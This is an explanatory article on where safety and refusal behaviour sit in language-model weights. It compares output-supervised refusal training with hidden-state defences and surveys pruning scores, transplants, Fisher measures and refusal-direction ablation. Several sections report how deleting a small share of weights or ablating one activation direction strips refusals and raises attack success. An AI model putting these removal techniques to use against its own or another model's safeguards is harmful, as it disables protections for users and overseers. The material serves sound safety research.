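# Where safety sits in a language model's weights after refusal fine-tuning and after hidden-state losses

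## What does it mean to ask where a model's safety is?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns the text so far into numbers and, through a long series of multiplications and additions, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it general abilities, and then on a far smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. A finished model will normally decline to help with a fraud, and it learns to refuse mostly in that later stage. Training can only change numbers inside the model, so the tendency to refuse must be stored in some of those numbers. Several companies publish their models for anyone to download, so outside researchers can examine the numbers and look for it.

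### The parts of a transformer

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are arranged in large matrices, and each number in a matrix is called a weight entry. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers pass information to one another. Each token has a running list of numbers, its residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. The stream itself does no processing, and what an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

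Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (short for "multi-layer perceptron", also called the feed-forward part). Attention consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The MLP part processes each token separately. It contains thousands of MLP neurons, each of which adds its own list of numbers to the stream depending on how well the stream matches a particular pattern. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) conclude in *From Detection to Refusal* that, because a neuron cannot compare one token with another, neurons at the point where the reply begins can only strengthen or reshape a signal about the request that attention heads have already carried there.

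The literature uses "neuron" for two very different things. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) use it to mean a single weight entry. The other meaning is an MLP neuron, which includes all of its input and output weights. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, each MLP neuron has 12,288 entries, because each of the three MLP matrices in a layer contributes 4,096, the width of the residual stream. A percentage of "neurons" in one paper may therefore not be comparable with a percentage in another.

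### Two ways to train for safety

Most safety training is output-supervised, meaning that its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) depends on the tokens the model produces. In supervised refusal fine-tuning, the simplest version, developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and train the model to give the tokens of those refusals a higher probability. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at those tokens. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on that model family, reports that the company began this way, adding adversarial prompts paired with safe demonstrations to the general fine-tuning data.

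Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements instead of ready-made answers. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes answers, and training favours those that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the method fiddly, partly because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta trained a separate reward model for safety and collected harder adversarial prompts for this stage. It also generated answers with a safety reminder in the prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the reminder.

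Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known form, trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. In safety training, the preferred response can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer, and training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer, using a reference copy of the model as the baseline (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*). Outright refusal is no longer the only target of output-supervised training. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, which aims for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025).

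A hidden-state loss is computed on the activations at one or more layers rather than on output tokens. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that output supervision teaches a model to refuse but leaves its harmful internal states intact, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, representation rerouting, trains the model to make its activations on harmful text unlike those of the original model and to keep its activations on harmless text the same. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, push the activations on harmful text towards random noise. Their method, RepNoise, also includes some loss terms computed on output tokens, so the two families of loss overlap somewhat.

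### Four meanings of "where"

A researcher looking for where refusal sits can measure at least four things: which weights training changed, which weights refusal depends on, which weights are enough to transfer refusal to another model, and which activations carry the refusal signal. The answers can all differ, even in a very small network.

In an invented network with three units and five weights, the input is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The input feeds a detector unit, which feeds a relay unit, which feeds a refusal score. The network refuses when that score reaches 1. The input also feeds a topic unit, which affects only the tone of the wording. Each connection multiplies the value passing through it by its weight. Before safety training, the weight from detector to relay is zero, so the score is always 0 and the network answers every request.

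| Weight | Before training | After training | Set to zero in the trained network | Copied alone into the untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to detector | 1 | 1 | Refusal lost | No refusal |
| Detector to relay | 0 | 1 | Refusal lost | Refusal appears |
| Relay to refusal score | 1 | 1 | Refusal lost | No refusal |
| Input to topic unit | 1 | 1 | Refusal stays | No refusal |
| Topic unit to tone | 0.2 | 0.6 | Refusal stays | No refusal |

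Training changed two weights, detector-to-relay and topic-to-tone. Refusal needs all three weights in the chain from input to score, but changing the detector-to-relay weight alone is enough to make the untrained network refuse. All three units have an activation of 1 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, including the topic unit, which plays no part in refusing.

In real models, knowing which weights changed does rather little to show where safety is. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods left between 68.5% and 96% of weight entries unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The sparse changes were spread about evenly across nearly every matrix in every layer. Part of this sparsity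 comes from rounding. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that a training step smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost when the result is rounded. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounts for the format in its count and still finds the contrast, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of these models were learning mathematics or general preferences, so the figures describe kinds of training more than safety.

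Researchers find out which weights refusal needs through ablation, which means setting part of the model to zero and testing which abilities it has lost. But refusal also depends on general abilities. Wei and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as fraud. Deleting the weights behind that understanding destroys refusal along with much else. In the invented network, the input-to-detector weight might also help with questions about crime novels. Safety-critical weights are the narrower set whose removal weakens refusal much more than it weakens general ability. Wei and colleagues estimate that they make up about 3% of the weights in Llama 2's chat models.

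A weight transplant is the reverse test. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied chosen matrices from safety-trained models into models of the same architecture that lacked the safety training, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrids refused. The result of a transplant depends on the model that receives the weights. In the invented network, transplanting the detector-to-relay weight is enough only because the untrained version already has a working detector and a working link from relay to score; without them, the transplant would do nothing.

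Activations are the easiest of the four to over-interpret. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head of Llama 2, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the best-scoring heads damaged refusal less than removing the weight entries that Wei and colleagues had identified as safety-critical. Many of those heads may resemble the topic unit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, add that a part whose activations look decisive may only collect or amplify a signal that other weights produced, though they studied instruction following and not refusal. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a similar result for stored facts. Once the choice of layer was known, knowing which layers' activations carried a fact explained at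 most another 3.2% of the variation in how well an edit worked.

Activation evidence is stronger when an intervention supports it. Chu and colleagues identified attention heads that attend to the harmful word in a request, and others that push the reply towards refusal. When they zeroed the heads that detect harm, the refusal heads contributed less.

Two studies can therefore locate safety in different places without either being wrong. Zong and colleagues' transplants point to MLP weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) scores weights by how strongly a measure of safety responds to small changes in them. In standard models, the highest scores fall in the middle layers' value matrices, which are part of attention and help determine what a head copies. Each study concerns a particular measured behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap*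 (2026) cautions that finding localised refusal components in some models does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

### The conjecture and its rival

The question matters in practice because people keep training models after release. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that even harmless fine-tuning examples can compromise the safety of an instruction-tuned model. If refusal depends on few weights, a small update that happens to change them could remove it and leave the model otherwise as capable as before. Wei and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation and call for safety mechanisms that are "not so sparse". Dashtbani and Dmitrienko likewise treat the dependence on few neurons as a structural weakness, distinct from a model's susceptibility to cleverly worded prompts. Dependence on few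 weights is a plausible but incomplete explanation, since Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety-critical weights during later fine-tuning gave little protection.

Hidden-state losses might keep safety from being concentrated in a small share of the weights. Output supervision checks only the output tokens, so a small mechanism that gets them right is enough. A loss on the activations of many layers constrains each of those layers, and satisfying it might require changes throughout the network. Rosati and colleagues started from the finding that safety sits in a small share of the weights, and conjectured that RepNoise works because it reduces information about harm in the activations of every layer. The conjecture considered here extends theirs from activations to weights: hidden-state losses spread the safety-critical weights more widely than output supervision does. Output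 supervision may not necessarily concentrate them, though. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used preference optimisation to rebuild refusal in other parts of a model while switching off the neurons that refusal had relied on.

A wider spread helps only if it adds spare capacity. If the invented network has a second complete path from input to score, either path alone can bring the score to 1, so no single weight is indispensable. Splitting the same score across ten paths that contribute 0.1 each makes the network easier to break than it was with one path, because losing any one of the ten lowers the score to 0.9 and ends refusal.

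Hidden-state losses may instead only move the concentration of safety elsewhere in the weights. A few weights in an early layer can add something to the residual stream that every later layer receives, so activations may change at all depths even though the weights responsible are all in one place.

Rosati and colleagues' evidence fits either account. They compared the RepNoise model's weights layer by layer with those of a harmfully retrained model and found the differences spread fairly evenly, but they say they cannot be certain what such differences mean. They then repeated the defence on Llama 2 with some layers frozen and retrained each version on harmful data at three strengths. The undefended model ended with harmfulness scores of 0.47 to 0.74, and the fully defended one with 0.08 to 0.12. Freezing the last twelve layers during the defence made almost no difference (0.10 to 0.13).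 Freezing the middle layers had little effect under the weakest retraining but raised the score to about 0.55 under the other two, and freezing the earliest layers left no protection (0.72 to 0.73). Rosati and colleagues take this to confirm that an effective defence needs depth, but the results would look the same if the defence depended mainly on weights in the early and middle layers.

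## How do researchers find the weights that carry safety?

To find the weights that refusal depends on, researchers give every weight an easily computed score that estimates the effect of removing it, then delete a group of high-scoring weights and test the model once. Removing and testing each weight separately would take 7 billion tests for a model with 7 billion weights, and would still miss weights that matter only in combination. Most of these scores come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Researchers also compare or mix the weights of two models, or alter activations without changing the weights, but these methods define the location of safety differently.

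### Scoring single weights

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune image classifiers before training them. They imagined a switch on every weight, set to 1 if the weight is connected and 0 if it is removed. The quantity they wanted was the change in the loss when one switch goes from 1 to 0 and everything else stays the same. Since testing every switch would take too long, they calculated how fast the loss changes as a switch begins to turn down. That rate is the weight multiplied by its gradient (the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases), and the score is its absolute size:

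SNIP score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give every weight's score. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −4 scores 2, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.3.

Wei and colleagues adapted the score to safety by choosing the text on which they computed the loss, which is low when the model gives a particular response a high probability. They computed a safety score from harmful requests and refusals, and a utility score from ordinary requests and answers. They took the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that a weight's opposite effects on two examples wouldn't cancel out. But this also means that a weight that works against refusal can score as highly as one that produces it.

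Wanda (from "weights and activations") needs no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built on the observation that a few activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest. A modest weight on a huge input can affect a layer's output more than a large weight on a faint one. The score therefore multiplies the size of the weight by the norm of its input, meaning the square root of the summed squares of that input over all the tokens in the sample:

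Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Each weight is ranked only against the others in its row of the matrix, which all feed the same output. In language models, this worked better than ranking a whole layer together, but in image classifiers it did not.

SNIP and Wanda both address the second sense of "where", the weights that refusal depends on, but they estimate different effects of removing a weight. SNIP estimates the change in the final loss, while Wanda estimates the change in one layer's immediate output, whether or not later layers use it. A weight may therefore get a high Wanda score on refusals only because it is active whenever the model writes English.

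Neither score accounts for how weights work together. Suppose a model refuses whenever two weights add up to at least 1, its loss is the amount by which they fall short, and both weights equal 1. Their sum is well above the threshold, so a small change to either leaves the loss at zero, and both get a SNIP score of 0. The model would still refuse if one were deleted, but not if both were. Wanda can have the opposite problem and score weights too highly. If two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights changes nothing, even though each may have a high score. Sun, Liu and colleagues show that Wanda can be derived from an older pruning formula, which takes more computation, by leaving out the terms for how inputs vary together.

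Spreading safety across more weights would need to provide spare capacity, but a SNIP ranking can miss that capacity completely, as the example with two sufficient weights shows.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a whole set of weights at once. It attaches an on-off switch to every unit and trains all the switches together. Training penalises each switch that stays on, and any difference between the reduced network's output probabilities and the full model's. Yu and colleagues then test whether the behaviour survives when they keep only the selected units, and whether it disappears when they delete only those units. If a network has two complete paths to refusal, the penalty on switches favours keeping just one. That path passes the first test but fails the second, because the other path still works.

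Scores also depend on assumptions about how weights will change. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* notes that a plain gradient score suits equal changes to all weights, while SNIP suits changes in proportion to each weight's size. The paper's own score multiplies an estimate of each weight's standard deviation by the gradient of a safety rating. A second network produces this rating by judging the model's answers. The paper compared the rankings by adding random noise to equal numbers of top-ranked weights in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model. The attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1% under the new ranking, 37.6% under SNIP and 36.8% under Wanda. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting weights, so a test with noise may underrate it.

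Adding noise to randomly chosen weights left the attack success rate (ASR) at 15.6%, so disturbing just any weights does not have the same effect as disturbing those identified as carrying safety. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* warns that a change in behaviour after an edit at the suggested location gives an incomplete picture. Controls like this are necessary because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

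### Separating safety from general ability

A weight with a high safety score may also be one the model needs for everything. Wei and colleagues use a set difference to exclude such weights. They take the weights with the highest safety scores in each row and drop those that are also among the highest by utility score.

In an invented example, a weight matrix has two rows and three columns, one column for each input. The inputs have norms of 2, 4 and 1 on the safety text and 4, 1 and 1 on the utility text. Multiplying the size of each weight by the norm of its input gives that weight's Wanda score on each text.

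| Position | Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Row 1, input 2 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| Row 1, input 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Row 2, input 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Row 2, input 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Row 2, input 3 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

The weights with the two highest safety scores are 5 and −2 in row 1, and 3 and −4 in row 2. Dropping the weight with the highest utility score in each row removes the 5 and the 3, which leaves −2 and −4 as the safety-critical weights. A stricter rule that drops the top two utility scores in each row leaves only −2. The −4 matters equally to both kinds of text, so whether it counts as safety-critical depends on the cut-off. The −2 is much more clearly safety-critical, because its safety score is four times its utility score.

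The highest safety score in each row belongs to a weight that matters even more for ordinary answers. Deleting the top-scoring safety weights without the subtraction should therefore badly damage the model, and in Llama 2 it cut accuracy on general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. A damaged model can also be wrongly scored as unsafe, because Wei and colleagues count any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, even gibberish. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) adds a second measure for this reason, in which a separate model checks whether the reply is actually harmful.

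Set difference excludes the weights that safety shares with general ability, which can make comparisons between training methods misleading. If a new method tied refusal more closely to those shared weights, the set would shrink and safety would look more concentrated, even though it had become harder to remove without ruining the model. Wei and colleagues suggest making safety-critical weights hard to isolate as a way to build safer models. The size of the set is therefore a poor measure of fragility unless it comes with a curve showing how much general ability the model loses as it loses refusal.

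### Splitting a matrix by direction

A change to a layer can be simple even if it alters every weight. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. Each component's singular value measures its strength.

Wei and colleagues' method, ActSVD, applies SVD to the outputs a layer produces on chosen text, and not to the weight matrix alone. It finds the output directions that account for most of what the layer does while the model writes refusals, and repeats this for ordinary answers. If Πˢ keeps only the part of an output along the leading safety directions, and Πᵘ does the same for utility, the piece that Wei and colleagues remove from the weight matrix W is

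ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an output as it is. From right to left, the formula takes the layer's output, keeps the part along the safety directions and discards whatever lies along the utility directions. Like set difference, it addresses which weights refusal depends on, but it does so in rank components.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, ordinary answers use the utility direction (1, 0), and refusals use (0.6, 0.8). When the layer produces (0.6, 0.8), the formula removes (0, 0.8) and leaves (0.6, 0). When it produces the ordinary output (1, 0), the formula removes (0, 0.48) and leaves (1, −0.48). The part along the utility direction is unchanged, but the output now has a second component that ordinary answers did not have before. This might affect later layers, so researchers still need to test the model's general ability after the edit.

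Stable rank measures how many directions account for most of a matrix's size. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is (9 + 1 + 1)/9 = 11/9, or about 1.2, because a single direction dominates. For 2, 2 and 2, it is (4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. Ordinary rank, which counts the singular values above zero, is 3 in both cases. The stable rank of the difference between a model's weights before and after training measures how many directions account for most of the change. It therefore describes "where" in the first sense, what training changed, and doesn't show whether the change affects refusal.

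Spread over directions and spread over weight entries are different properties. A 3-by-3 matrix of ones has nine non-zero entries but a stable rank of 1, while the identity matrix of the same size has three non-zero entries and a stable rank of 3. Researchers who claim that a training method "spreads" safety therefore need to specify which kind of spread they mean.

### Comparing layers and freezing them

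The distance between two models' versions of a layer is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. It shows how far safety training moved the layer only if one model is a copy of the other from before that training. Rosati and colleagues measured distances from a harmfully retrained model, so their figures combine the effects of the defence and the harmful training.

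Weights can change a lot without affecting a model's behaviour. In the MLP layers of Llama models, for example, doubling every weight in the up-projection (one of the two matrices applied to the input) and halving every weight in the matrix that produces the output leaves the layer's behaviour exactly the same. But if a model refuses when a score reaches 1 and the score is exactly 1, a tiny change to one weight can end refusal.

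Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while the rest of the model trains. This tests whether training has to change that layer to produce the behaviour, which makes it a causal version of the first sense. The evidence it gives is limited, because a frozen layer still computes and refusal may depend on it heavily. If freezing makes no difference, training may have produced the behaviour by changing other layers instead.

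One of Rosati and colleagues' results is hard to explain by where the defence sits in the weights. As the previous section described, freezing the last twelve layers while training the RepNoise defence hardly weakened it. But freezing only the final layer during that training led to a harmfulness score of 0.67 after one of the three retraining attacks, compared with 0.12 for the full defence and 0.13 with all twelve layers frozen. If the defence simply needed changes in the final layer, freezing eleven more layers should not have helped. The two versions with frozen layers may have reached different solutions, or the result may be partly chance. Repeating the training from different random starts would help distinguish these explanations.

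Wei and colleagues froze safety-critical weights during later fine-tuning to test whether keeping those weights unchanged preserves safety. They did not test whether safety training had needed to change them.

### Moving weights between models

Weight transplants, such as those by Zong and colleagues, address the third sense of "where": which weights are enough to transfer refusal. A natural summary is the share of the gap between the recipient and the safety-trained model that the transplant closes:

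share recovered = (hybrid − recipient) / (safety-trained − recipient)

If the recipient refuses 10% of harmful requests, the safety-trained model 90% and the hybrid 50%, the transplant has recovered half the gap. In *Weight Patching*, Sun and colleagues use a fraction of the same form for single attention heads and MLP neurons. They measure how closely an internal activation matches the pattern associated with following instructions, rather than counting outputs.

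Testing every neuron by transplant would again take too long, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients by adding up Δw × ∂F/∂w over the neuron's weights. Here Δw is the difference between the two models' values for a weight, and F is the measured behaviour. SNIP uses the same kind of estimate, but for setting a weight to zero instead of to its trained value. A weight that safety training never changed can therefore get a high SNIP score, while its estimated transplant effect is exactly zero. The two methods can identify different parts of the same model, and both can be correct.

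Transplants show interactions that single-weight scores miss. Zong and colleagues added safety-trained blocks of four MLP layers one at a time, always choosing the block that brought the most new refusals. In five of six sequences, adding another block at some point lowered the number of refusals. A block's effect therefore depends on which others are already in place, and the effects of blocks tested singly don't add up to the effect of the whole.

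Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the recipient answered. This makes the contrast sharp, but the resulting percentages don't describe harmful requests in general. Sun and colleagues add that a trained model may differ from its counterpart in more than the ability under study, so a transplant can bring other changes with it. Zong and colleagues also note that their results show where the relevant information is stored, but not how the model uses it.

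### Sensitivity to small changes

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a single weight, it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a response. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight to estimate the effect of removing it, but Fisher information does not include the weight's size. It therefore suits questions about small changes, such as those made by later fine-tuning. It belongs with the second sense because it measures which weights a behaviour is sensitive to. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) used it to decide which weights to keep near their old values while a network learned a new task.

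*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines the true Fisher information as an average over responses sampled from the model itself. The "empirical" version averages over responses in a data set, and safety studies have used it with refusals as the responses. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical version does not generally capture the curvature of the loss, although researchers often compute it for that purpose.

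The true and empirical Fisher information can be far apart, even in a model with one parameter. Suppose that parameter sets the probability p of refusing a harmful request through the standard logistic curve. The true Fisher information is then p(1 − p), and the empirical version computed on refusals is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher information | Empirical version, refusals only |
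|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

A model that hardly ever refuses has the same true value as one that nearly always does, but its empirical value is almost ten thousand times larger.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes the empirical Fisher for each weight matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue, the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, as a measure of sharpness. Safety training lowered this eigenvalue roughly a hundredfold in most layers, which the paper describes as a flatter safety geometry. In the one-number model, the same drop would occur just because refusals became more likely. Comparisons between layers of the same model are more reliable, because the likelihood of refusal affects all the layers to a similar degree.

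Guo and colleagues also measure concentration, by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the sum of the 64 largest. It was 0.49 for refusals and 0.27 for answers to science questions. They measured this on the baseline model, before safety training, so that training can't have caused the difference. One possible reason is that refusals are much more alike than science answers, and similar texts tend to produce similar gradients.

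### Removing a direction from the activations

The fourth sense concerns activations, and the main tool is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues average a model's activations on harmful requests, subtract the average on harmless ones and scale the difference to length 1. To ablate this direction, r, they remove from each activation x the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

With x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the product x · r is 2. The formula therefore subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves a new activation of (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r.

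Ablating the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, and adding it to activations on harmless requests tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that both were true in 13 chat models. A classifier trained to predict harmfulness from activations cannot provide this causal evidence. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) similarly found that ranking neurons tied to a particular language by how strongly they fire gave a different order from ranking them by their estimated effect on the loss, because a neuron can be very active without the model relying on it.

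A model can have a single refusal direction in its activations even when refusal is spread over many weights, because weights in dozens of layers can all contribute along that direction.

Any ablation can also do damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that an activation with a direction removed is not guaranteed to remain meaningful to the model, and reports that one model produced nonsense after such a removal. Setting parts of a network to zero has similar problems, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) says these problems have cast doubt on older localisation studies.

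Researchers can check whether an effect is specific to the direction they removed by also removing a random one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in a study of replies that derail, a different behaviour from refusal. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the derailments persisted. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of them.

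### What a count of "neurons" counts

Yu and colleagues use "neuron" in a third sense, different from the weight entry and the MLP neuron already described. Their "generalized" definition covers any single output of any weight matrix, including the matrices in attention.

There is no fixed rate for converting between counts of weights, neurons and rank components. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 12,288 weights per MLP neuron, so deleting one weight from every MLP neuron would remove about 0.008% of the MLP weights but affect every neuron. Deleting the same number of weights by removing whole neurons would affect fewer than one neuron in ten thousand. Removing a single rank component can change every weight in a matrix.

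### How stable are the locations?

If a model has a definite set of safety weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten data sets and four published methods. They could not reproduce the results of the method that locates safety in whole layers. For the others, they divided the number of units found with all ten data sets by the number found with at least one. This overlap was 0.28 to 0.46 for SNIP and 0.55 to 0.72 for Wanda. After they removed the weights also important for utility, it fell to 0.15 to 0.26 for SNIP and 0.25 to 0.37 for Wanda. They conclude that current techniques don't reliably identify a safety region independent of the data.

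Overlap across ten sets can be low even when the sets are similar, though. If ten sets of 100 weights share a core of 90, and the other 10 in each set appear nowhere else, the overlap is 90/(90 + 100), or 0.47, even though any two sets agree on 90% of their members. A shared core of 71 weights gives an overlap of about 0.20. Low figures can therefore occur with a substantial common core, but they don't demonstrate one. Wanda's greater stability is also weak evidence that it finds safety more accurately, because one of the two factors in its formula, the size of each weight, doesn't depend on the data.

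The drop in agreement between data sets after removing utility weights is the more worrying result, because researchers label the remaining weights safety-critical. Much of the agreement came from weights that the model also needs for ordinary requests. A comparison between two training methods should therefore use the same requests, unit and cut-off for both models, and repeat the measurement on several data sets. Otherwise, a difference in how widely safety appears to be spread could come from the measurement alone.

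## How small is the part of a refusal-trained model that carries its safety?

Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that deleting less than 3% of the weight entries in Llama 2's chat models ends most of their refusals. Later counts, in other models and other units, range from about 0.2% to 9%, though the percentages are hard to compare with one another. All of these models had output-supervised training, so the counts are the baseline for judging whether a hidden-state loss spreads safety more widely. Researchers who used a different method to look for a separate safety region found none.

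### The first count

Wei and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. They took 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection, using 420 to score weights and 100 for testing. They measured attack success in three ways. The first test used ordinary requests with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation. The second added strings of characters optimised to defeat refusal. The third drew five varied answers to each request and counted an attack as successful if any answer was not a refusal.

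General ability here is the average accuracy over six sets of yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The intact 7-billion-weight model scored 0.58. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the sets offer two options and the other three usually offer four.

Removing 2.4% of the weight entries, chosen by set difference, raised the plain attack success rate (ASR) in the smaller model from about 0 to 0.92 and lowered accuracy to 0.51. In the larger model, removing 1.7% raised the ASR to 0.96, with accuracy at 0.54. The smaller model lost about a third of its accuracy above the guessing level, though Wei and colleagues describe general ability as largely unaffected.

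When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction of utility weights, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the strongest safety component from each matrix lowered it almost as much, to 0.38.

The amount of removal needed also depended on how strong the attack was. The optimised strings never worked on the intact 13-billion-weight model, but removing 0.93% of its individual weights made them work on 92% of requests. Plain requests still succeeded only 16% of the time, and accuracy stayed at 0.60. A model can therefore lose most of its resistance to attack and still look safe in ordinary use.

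The results for rank components are weaker than the usual summary suggests. Wei and colleagues compared edits that changed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 components in each matrix, hence the 2.5% figure. The best of these edits left the smaller model's accuracy at 0.57 to 0.59 but raised its plain ASR only to about 0.7. In the larger model, plain ASR stayed between 0.30 and 0.41 when accuracy was at least 0.60, and reached 0.91 only when accuracy dropped to 0.52. The jump in plain ASR to over 90% with a modest loss of accuracy therefore comes mainly from edits to individual weights.

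Wei and colleagues set both percentages as limits on the edits they compared, so neither marks a natural boundary in the model. In the smaller model, edits of at most six components per matrix damaged refusal about as much as edits of up to 96. The best results also came from a search over many cut-offs, so they are somewhat inflated.

Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weight entries for safety with the top 5% for general ability. The two sets overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers, and so did the leading output directions for safety and general ability. Low overlap makes safety easier to remove from a layer without harming general ability, but it doesn't show that the layer holds more of the model's safety.

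They also tried deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores, because some of them might work against refusal. In the smaller model, this made attacks that sample several answers slightly less successful and kept accuracy above 0.5, whereas deleting 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below that level. Safety improved less consistently in the larger model, where pruning by Wanda scores made the attacks more successful.

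In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) pursue this idea more directly by removing weights associated with unsafe answers. They report far fewer unsafe answers and better resistance to attack, with little loss of ability. They argue that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF encourage preferred responses but leave the parts that produce harmful ones in place. Zou and colleagues made a similar argument about harmful internal states.

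### Later counts

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use "neuron" in yet another sense, for one row or column of any weight matrix. They score a neuron N by how far a layer's output h moves when they switch N off during a harmful request x:

importance = ‖h without N (x) − h(x)‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance exceeds a threshold on every harmful request in the collection. The method requires no refusal text. In this basic form, it does not exclude neurons that are also important for ordinary requests.

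When Zhao and colleagues switched off selected neurons, about 0.5% of the total, the average ASR rose from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama 2 7B, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 36.7% to 86.5% in a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by at most about 3 percentage points. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points with the selected neurons off, compared with at most 2.2 points for random neurons. As more of the selected neurons were switched off, refusal changed little at first and then dropped abruptly, at about 0.3% of neurons in Llama 2 and 0.1% in Mistral.

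The share they found applies to one language. They repeated the search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the sets for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. A combined set covering refusals in all five languages could be several times larger.

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) give a reason to expect the part of a model that carries its safety to be small. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning, so they hypothesize that safety training teaches it only whether to answer or refuse, along with some standard ways of refusing. They treat the choice between answering and refusing as a two-way classification and infer that a few units should be enough for it.

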